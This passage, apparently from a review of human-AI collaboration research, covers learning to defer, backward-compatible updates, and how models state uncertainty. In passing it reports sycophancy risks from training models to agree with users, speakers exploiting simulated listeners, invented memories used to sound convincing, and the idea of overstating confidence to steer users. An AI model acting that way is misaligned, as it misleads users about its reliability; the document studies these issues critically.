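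Bansal and colleagues suggest ways to make the assumed user more realistic. The developer could assume that the user accepts a confident answer with a probability below one, and estimate that probability from past behaviour. The developer could also assume that the user judges the model by features of the situation instead of its stated confidence, as a driver might learn to override an autopilot in strong sun glare. Both changes would make training harder, and the researchers had already struggled to raise empirical utility with the simple user. They also warn that accepting confident answers without thinking can be dangerous, since a model that has been reliable can fail with high confidence when conditions change.

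### Learning to defer

In the team-utility approach, the person chooses when to use the model, whereas under deferral, the model passes some cases to a person and decides the rest. An older method, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, so it passes on those it is least sure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that this method ignores how well the person will do. If a model is poor at detecting a rare, non-pigmented form of melanoma but the doctor is even worse, the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

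Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients with a rare condition and 50 with a common one. The model correctly diagnoses 60% of the rare cases and 80% of the common ones, while the doctor correctly diagnoses 50% and 96%. The model alone would make 70 correct diagnoses. If it hands the rare cases to the doctor because its confidence is lower on them, the total drops to 25 + 40 = 65. If it instead hands over the common cases, where the doctor is more accurate than the model, the total rises to 30 + 48 = 78.

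Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the person's own expected error, and called the result *learning to defer*. Training then minimises:

system loss = model's loss on the cases it keeps + person's loss on the cases it passes on

They tested this on records of criminal defendants and patients. The simulated decision-maker in each case was a second classifier with information the model lacked, such as a patient's main condition. In one test, the researchers made the decision-maker unreliable for some groups by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients. Models that had learned to defer handed it fewer of those cases and more of the others. At every rate of deferral, overall accuracy was higher than with rejection learning, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker outperformed both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier.

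Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simpler way to train such a system. They add "defer" to the list of labels that the model can choose from. For each training example, the loss is:

loss = −log(output for the right label) − [expert is right] × log(output for "defer")

The bracket equals 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. When the expert was right, the model can also lower its loss by deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on this loss leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the outputs settle at 0.7 ÷ 1.9 = 0.37 for the answer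 and 0.9 ÷ 1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the model defers.

A simpler alternative is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the classifier's limited capacity. Suppose the expert is perfect on one of two groups of patients. A classifier trained by itself will try to fit both groups and may fit neither well, while one trained together with the deferral rule can concentrate on the group where the expert is less reliable. In simulations of this situation with linear models, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the alternative. It also needed less data. With only 2,000 small photographs for training and a simulated expert who knew half of the categories, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the alternative 62.3%.

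Another test used a simulated expert, whose answers were sampled from labels that crowd workers had given to the same kind of photograph. The expert alone would have scored about 95.2%. The joint method scored 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the alternative, but it passed 48% of the images to the expert, while the alternative passed on 21%. The extra accuracy therefore came with more than twice as much human work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an expert's time, which the loss can include but this comparison left out.

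Deferral can also make a system less fair, even when the person is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on flagging hateful or offensive tweets. They measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator, but 0.449 when the system assigned each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly. Testing the person and the model separately would have missed this problem, so developers need to test the combined system for fairness.

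Learning to defer requires examples of people's decisions, which are expensive to collect. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that reduce the number of examples needed by choosing which cases to show an expert. Later research, much of it cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), covers systems with several experts, deliberate attacks and questions for language models. But *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out that this research typically concerns a single choice about who should make a prediction. In a longer task, the person and the model may need to hand work back and forth, and a model that performs well alone may still coordinate poorly with people.

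Deferral may also change the person's behaviour. Recorded decisions usually come from people who saw easy and hard cases mixed together. Someone who sees only the cases a model defers may get a long run of difficult ones, and may take the model's uncertainty as a hint about the answer. A system trained on the old decisions could then overestimate how well the person will do.

### Learning to complement people

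Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models to decide when a person's answer is worth its cost. For each case, the system either answers by itself or pays a cost *c* to ask a person. A standard approach would train the most accurate model first and then add a rule for asking. Wilder and colleagues trained both together. During training, the system does not make a firm choice but blends the two answers:

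blended answer = q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer

loss = error of the blended answer + c × q

Here *q* is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the system favours asking the person. When *q* is close to 1, the model's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training mainly improves the model's answers on the cases it will handle alone.

They tested this with recorded answers from real people. In one task, volunteers for the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo had classified images of galaxies, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the right answer. In the other, pathologists had looked for spreading breast cancer in 127 images of lymph nodes under realistic time pressure, and another pathologist with unlimited time had provided the right answers. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which combines errors with the cost of asking, for one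 of their two methods:

| Model | Average reduction on galaxies | Average reduction on lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.5% |
| Two layers, smaller | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| Two layers, larger | 8.9% | 0.03% |

The two-layer models had 50 and 100 units per layer for galaxies, and 20 and 50 for lymph nodes. Joint training helped most when the model was simple. A simple model cannot get every case right, so it matters more which ones it gets wrong. This suggests that joint training would help little with a large modern model on a task it can do almost perfectly, and more where errors are unavoidable, for example because the person has information that the model lacks. The benefit also tended to grow when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer twice as much as a false alarm, because training then had to prioritize avoiding one kind of error over the other.

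In the lymph-node results, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. In exchange, it made more errors in another group, where the pathologists were almost always right. The first group held only about 13 of the 127 images, so the improvement there amounts to about four images, and total loss fell by about 2%.

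The recorded answers make this test more realistic than one with simulated experts. But the people gave their answers before the system existed, so the test cannot show whether they would have answered differently while working with it.

### Updates that break what users have learned

A model's users also change over time. After months with a system, a doctor may know which of its answers to check, but a new version can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The old version is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The new version is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

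Suppose the old version makes five errors in 100 patients, all on younger patients, and the doctor catches them because she checks every younger patient. The new version makes two errors, both on elderly patients, whom she does not check. The model makes three fewer errors, but the number of wrong decisions rises from zero to two.

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, which might be on every blue square, for example.

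Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the update added no new kinds of error, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. They did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The experiment shows that an update can make people do worse even when it improves accuracy. The effect may differ in size in real work, where errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue and square" and people seldom learn the right answer immediately.

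To compare versions, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new versions were better at separating the two outcomes in every test, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the low end, the new version got 60% of the cases wrong that the old version had got right. These large changes partly reflect the small first training set, and a mature product may change less between versions.

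Developers can reduce the problem by giving new errors extra weight during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + w × ordinary loss on the cases the old version got right

With *w* = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate weight usually improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while very high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. They tested this method on data sets but not with people. A simpler variant, which trains the new version to imitate the old one, also copies the old version's mistakes.

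The right weight on preserving the earlier model's correct predictions depends on the user, because a prediction that one person relied on may not matter to another. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the loss to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

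Researchers now often call a new error of this kind a *negative flip*, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines as a case that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined negative flips in six updates of openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers became wrong, especially on harder tasks, and the best warning sign varied with the type of task. Users therefore cannot assume that the answers an old model was sure of will still be right after an update. A developer could at least keep a set of tasks for which users are known to rely on the model, and report which of them a new version fails.

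### Agreeing with people and correcting them

A model that corrects people's mistakes has to disagree with them, and people may stop listening to a model that often disagrees. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built this possibility into their description of the user. When people feel confident, they follow their own judgment. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with them in the cases where they are confident:

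probability of following the AI = 1 − share of confident cases where the AI disagrees

Suppose a person is right in 50% of the cases where they are unsure. One model specialises in those cases and another specialises in agreeing with the person:

| Advice from | Agreement in confident cases | AI right in unsure cases | Pair right in unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to correct | 60% | 80% | 68% |
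| Model trained to agree | 95% | 60% | 59.5% |
| Each model in its own cases | 95% | 80% | 78.5% |

The first result is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The person ignores 40% of the good advice because the model has disagreed with them elsewhere.

Amin and colleagues prove that one model cannot always reach both goals. The proof covers logistic regression and similar simple models, for which the best settings for agreeing with people differ from the best settings for correcting them. As the model approaches the best settings for agreement, and as long as the two goals require opposite changes to it, each further gain in agreement causes a larger loss of accuracy in the cases where people need help. The proof does not rule out a single, more flexible model that behaves differently in the two kinds of case. The ensemble they propose is itself a system that does this.

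Their ensemble trains one model to copy people's judgments where they are confident and another to be right where they are unsure. For each new case it shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it does not need to know how the person feels. The researchers tested it on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse:

| Type of AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
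|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the joint result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone scored 65.1%. The ensemble gave the best joint result, but this was still 7.5 percentage points below the ensemble's own accuracy, so there was augmentation without complementarity. The comparison also favours the ensemble because it uses two networks. On its own, it was 12.7 points more accurate than the standard model, so better advice may explain much of the joint gain. Comparing it with an ensemble of two ordinary models would help separate the two effects. Amin and colleagues also stopped training the individual models early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute.

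The researchers simulated people's judgments and confidence using labels that people had given 500 of the images in a pilot study. No one made actual decisions with these models. The simulated people followed the formula above, so the results show what would happen if agreement builds reliance in this way, not whether it does. Amin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged an AI largely by whether it agreed with them when they felt sure.

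Another risk, if the approach works as intended, is that the agreeing model learns to repeat people's confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, because confident people there ignore advice, but agreement can make real people more certain of a wrong answer. Training a model to agree with confident users also comes close to training it to be sycophantic. And if agreement on easy cases makes people follow the AI on hard ones, they are relying on it for a poor reason, because one model's agreement is no evidence of the other's accuracy. A safer version might train the first model on the correct answers and show people its record, so that any trust it gains reflects its accuracy.

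### Guarantees over many conversations

All of these training methods depend on assumptions or data about how people will behave. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, avoid this by controlling the AI's errors directly. In their setting, the person and the AI discuss a problem over several rounds, and in each round both give a set of answers that they consider possible. The AI has to meet two requirements:

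- It should rarely leave out the right answer when the person's set contains it. Noorani and colleagues call such an error *counterfactual harm*, because the person might have been right without the AI.
- When the person's set lacks the right answer, the AI's set should often include it. They call this complementarity, although it does not require the pair to do better than the AI alone.

The user of the method decides when each requirement applies. For example, the first requirement could apply whenever the person's latest set contains the right answer, only when the person has included it twice in a row, or whenever the person has mentioned it at any point.

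The AI includes an answer if one minus its estimated probability is no higher than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it includes every answer that it considers at least 10% likely. It uses one threshold for answers in the person's set and another for answers outside it. After each problem, the system learns the right answer and adjusts both:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − target)

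The error is 1 if the AI broke the requirement and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the steps. If the result would be negative, the threshold becomes zero. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.095 after an error and falls by 0.005 after a problem without one. One error therefore cancels out 19 problems without errors, which keeps the long-run rate near one in 20. Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* problems:

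average error rate ≤ target + (1 + η) ÷ (ηT)

For the same target and step size, the limit is 16% after 100 problems and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds however the person or the AI behaves, even if people change their habits over time.

The guarantee is weaker than it may appear because it counts errors as a share of all problems. If the person has the right answer in 20% of problems, a 5% target allows the AI to omit that answer in a quarter of those. The guarantee is also an average, so the errors could fall mostly on one group of users or patients. An AI could satisfy both requirements by listing every possible answer, which would not help anyone, so developers also need to check the size of the sets. The system also has to be given the right answer after every problem, which is rarely possible in medicine or law.

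Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 online participants in a total of 1,000 trials. Each participant saw a cluttered image for one second, gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, and then revised the range over two rounds with an AI. In one version of the system, people gave up a correct range in 5.1% of trials when the AI's set contained the right answer and in 35.3% when it did not. In another version, people whose range was wrong found the right answer in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set contained it and in 6.4% when it did not.

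These differences may partly reflect how hard the images were, since an AI is more likely to miss the answer on a hard image and people are also less sure. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions. People gave up correct answers more often when the target for counterfactual harm was 30% than when it was 5%, and recovered from mistakes more often when the second requirement was stricter. So the targets influenced people's decisions, although these comparisons do not show whether people did better than they would have alone. The method also needs a list of possible answers, so it works for tasks such as diagnosis or counting but not for writing an essay or giving career advice.

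## Stating uncertainty so that people can use it

Most of the methods in the previous section need some measure of the model's confidence, and some also need users to see and believe it. Users of language models usually see only text, so they have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers have studied how well people do this and have trained models to write in ways that make it easier.

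### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

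Suppose that a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.11. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the result doesn't show that this model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third.

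A model can be perfectly calibrated without giving any clue to which answers are wrong, so researchers also measure discrimination, often with the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores only 0.59.

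Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the developer can relabel them as 80%. Relabelling all three groups in the table this way would remove the calibration error but leave their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Discrimination also matters more as models improve. A model that is right 98% of the time and reports 100% confidence on every answer has a calibration error of only 0.02, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

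### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) distinguishes three quantities. *Internal confidence* comes from the model's calculations, such as the probability it assigns to the answer it chose. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its confidence, as a number or in words such as "probably". *Perceived confidence* is how confident the text sounds to readers. A model might assign a probability of 60% to an answer and write "I'm fairly sure", which a reader might take to mean 85%.

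A model's internal confidence can be quite accurate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the largest models tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as they saw the options before choosing. For open questions, a developer can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "true". The developer can also generate many answers and count how often the same one appears.

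Much of this accuracy disappears when models put their confidence into text. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedging words, and finally numbers the model stated. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. Training models to follow instructions worsened the calibration of their internal probabilities but improved the calibration of what they stated.

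### What people take from an ordinary answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's answers and explanations convey its internal confidence to readers. The experiments involved 301 people and three models that are now obsolete: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

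In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them much better. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*: readers' estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose many questions on which the models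 had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People may overestimate a model by less on everyday questions that it usually gets right.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure each explanation sounded and how long it was. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shorter ones 24 to 34. A third type gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase). A developer who rewards a model for thorough answers may therefore make its wrong answers more convincing.

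Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has committed to an answer may also produce text that fits it, much as people find extra reasons for a choice they have already made. The experiments did not test either explanation.

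Readers gave lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", as intended. The researchers used this effect to simulate a better system by keeping only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed. No participant used a system whose phrases always matched, so the effect in practice could be smaller, or larger if users learned that the phrases were informative.

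Matching phrases improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning helps only if the person can act on it, such as by looking up the answer, asking someone else or putting off the decision.

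### Expressions of doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Small changes in wording can therefore have large effects. Most people still relied on an answer given with "I believe", though the phrase might seem modest. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. People also saw the phrases without real model answers, which would have given them an explanation to judge as well.

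Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some participants also saw responses that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's answers and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight responses were wrong. In two groups, half of the responses began with doubt, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which responses expressed doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which ones were wrong.

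| | AI without doubt | AI with first-person doubt | AI with impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and were more accurate than when it expressed no doubt. A further analysis suggests that this was because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The effects of impersonal doubt were smaller and could be due to chance. However, agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two wordings, so these results do not establish that first-person wording works better. The only clear difference between them was that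 people were less willing to use the system that expressed doubt in the first person. A company that measures success by how much people use its product would therefore have a reason to avoid the wording with the best evidence of improving accuracy.

Expressions of doubt seem to have helped partly by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that did not. This may explain why accuracy rose here but not in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where participants had little else to rely on. The first-person group was about as accurate on answers without doubt (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%), and well above the group that never saw doubt (63.9%) in both cases. Seeing the system express doubt a few times may have made people more careful with all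 of its answers.

The group without AI was the most accurate, because the AI was right only half the time and made people less likely to search for themselves. Participants did their own search for only 19.1% of answers when the AI expressed no doubt, compared with 92.9% when they had no AI. If the AI had usually been right, expressing doubt at random would also have led people to reject good answers.

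### The same doubt in different languages

Readers disagree about what a hedge means, and developers cannot assume that a phrase will have the same effect after translation. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers expressing different degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Ten native speakers of each language then gave a lower and an upper limit for how confident the AI seemed that each answer was correct. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide, so even individual readers did not take a phrase to mean an exact probability.

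Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most other groups to phrases meant to express low confidence, while Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to phrases meant to express high confidence. But each group read different phrases, which the same model wrote in different languages. The model may have written stronger hedges in Japanese than in Italian. The researchers also excluded people whose ratings were far from the intended meaning, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. This removes careless participants, but it may also remove people who really read the phrases differently.

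These ratings measure perceived confidence, which is only one influence on reliance. Rathi and colleagues (2025), cited by Terranova and colleagues, argue that reliance on AI also varies by culture. If so, two groups might read "probably" the same way and still differ in how often they act on the answer. A developer would have to test both interpretation and reliance in each language.

### Training a model against a listener

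A developer could tell a model to add hedges, but the model might add them in the wrong places. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, instead trained models on how a listener responds to their answers. The method uses one language model as the speaker and another as the listener:

1. The speaker writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions.
2. The researchers remove the answer itself from each text, so that the listener has to judge by the tone, detail and expressions of confidence around it.
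3. The listener estimates the probability that it would accept the answer. The researchers count it as accepted if this is above the median for the training data.
4. They compare the texts for each question. The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst of all.
5. They train the speaker to make the better text in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

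The method covers both explicit hedges and subtler signs of confidence, such as an invented memory of seeing the film in question. A wrong answer that sounds convincing counts against the speaker even if it doesn't say how confident the speaker is.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested a small model, Mistral-7B, with five human annotators who accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions. They excluded questions to which the annotators knew the answer:

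| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

The annotators accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This is a large improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones, though it comes from few people and one kind of question. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training with a listener, because the annotators did not see answers from a version of the model that the researchers trained only to prefer right answers. The listener-trained models did better than that version in a test with a simulated listener.

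Some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer. In a separate automated test, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, although the training data contained no examples of declining. The trained model also gave more detail when it was right and was sometimes rude, adding "Duh" to its answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer answers whether or not they are right, so detail is a useful signal only if the model gives more of it when its answer is likely to be right.

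A speaker can also learn messages that work only with its training partner. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker to describe one of three images so that a simulated listener could pick it out. With a large vocabulary, the speaker succeeded on 94% of new images with the listener it had trained with, but on only 36% with a new listener, compared with 33% for guessing. Its messages were mostly nonsense, because it had learned to exploit the listener's overconfidence about unseen phrases. Training with a group of up to 30 listeners largely solved the problem, because they interpreted strange messages differently, which reduced the reward for them. The LACIE results with human annotators suggest that its speaker did not fail in this way, but any new speaker trained with a simulated listener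 also needs to be tested with listeners it did not train with.

### Training text that supports calibrated forecasts

Someone who reads several paragraphs may use them later to answer questions that the writer did not anticipate, which is harder than accepting or rejecting one answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor who reads a model's case report might conclude that there is a 60% chance of one disease and a 40% chance of another. If the model is linguistically calibrated, diagnoses that its readers give a 60% chance are correct 60% of the time.

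The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second language model combines them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary expresses about 90% confidence in that band. The first model then learns to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The model's reward is:

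reward = log(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

This reward favours honest confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's top answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the text leads the reader to a forecast of 70%, the average reward is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61. A forecast of 50% gives −0.69, and a forecast of 95% gives −0.93 because the reward is very low when the answer is wrong. No forecast does better than 70%. Under the expected-utility formula in the previous section, a model could raise its score by claiming 100% confidence.

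Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on trivia questions and compared it with a version trained only to be accurate. Human readers gave forecasts for 1,008 questions:

| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers' forecasts became much better calibrated with no loss of accuracy, but the size of the improvement depends on the instructions they received. The researchers told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, and kept only people who did this reliably on practice tasks. The model trained for accuracy did not state its confidence, so readers treated its claims as certain. Its calibration error of 0.404 is therefore its error rate, 100% − 59.6%. Ordinary readers would probably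 have had some doubts, which would make the improvement smaller.

The benefit carried over only partly to other topics. With simulated readers, the error on biomedical questions fell from 0.620 to 0.342, so forecasts were still about 34 points from the truth on average. On biographies, a task the model had not trained on, it fell from 0.601 to 0.266. GPT-4, a much stronger model, reached 0.210 on the biographies when the researchers simply asked it to state its uncertainty as probabilities.

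Calibrated text can include the right answer even when the model rates a wrong one as more likely. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the model trained for accuracy answered the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model also rated the Maxim gun as more likely, but gave the correct answer, the silencer, a 25% chance. The drawback is that nearly every sentence contains a hedge or a percentage. People in a hurry may not read them all, even if readers following instructions in an experiment do.

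### Newer methods and how far people have tested them

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects the wording of finished answers, which avoids retraining the model. The system first estimates the confidence in an answer, for example by generating 20 answers to the same question and counting how many agree. It then adjusts this estimate using past questions with known answers. If answers with an estimate of 90% were right only 70% of the time, the system lowers the estimate to about 70%. Finally, it looks up hedging phrases that readers would take to mean about 70%, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

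The look-up step stores a range of interpretations for each phrase instead of a single number. This lets the system distinguish a phrase that everyone takes to mean about 70% from one that some readers take to mean 50% and others 90%. Yeh and colleagues also introduced a measure that penalises a wrong impression more heavily when readers agree on it. On three sets of questions and five models, their method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. It worked best when the confidence came from agreement among repeated answers, but generating 20 answers each time takes a lot of computation.

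These tests used language models in place of human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings of hedged statements but do not report a trial in which people read the rewritten answers. In the seven-language study by Terranova and colleagues, people rated phrases but did not use them to make decisions. The human tests of the two 2024 training methods therefore still provide more direct evidence, although the models they used are obsolete. Neither test measured whether people made better decisions in their own work.

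### When calibrated confidence is not enough

Band and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect calibration to improve decisions. Someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from each way of acting on them, so choosing the action with the lowest expected loss is the best use of those forecasts. This guarantee applies to the forecast the reader acts on, and it no longer holds if the reader changes a calibrated model's number.

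Suppose a reader discounts every stated confidence by moving it a quarter of the way towards 50%. If the model's stated confidence is 80%, and this is correct, the reader believes 72.5%. If the reader accepts only answers that seem at least 75% likely to be right, as in the previous section's example, they will solve the case alone. With the payoffs in that example, solving it alone is worth 0.5, while accepting the answer would have been worth 0.6. If the stated confidence were 90% instead, the reader would believe 80% and accept the answer. A developer who knows how people discount advice could therefore help users by overstating the model's confidence. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight, so users like them might benefit.

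The same adjustment harms a reader who takes numbers literally. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the adjusted figure is about 77%. The literal reader accepts the answer, which is worth 0.4, although solving the case alone would have been worth 0.5. Developers rarely know which kind of reader they have, and one person may discount advice on a familiar subject and take it literally on another.

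The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some support for adjusting confidence downwards, since expressions of doubt made people more accurate even when they were unrelated to the AI's errors. But this AI's answers had sounded certain when only half of them were right, so adding doubt gave people a more accurate impression of its reliability overall. If a developer added random doubt to the answers of a model that is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 doubted answers would be right. People would waste time checking them and would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

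LACIE also departs from neutral calibration on purpose, because it treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that this may not suit every use. Caution makes sense for questions about drug doses but may annoy someone who wants ideas for a quiz.

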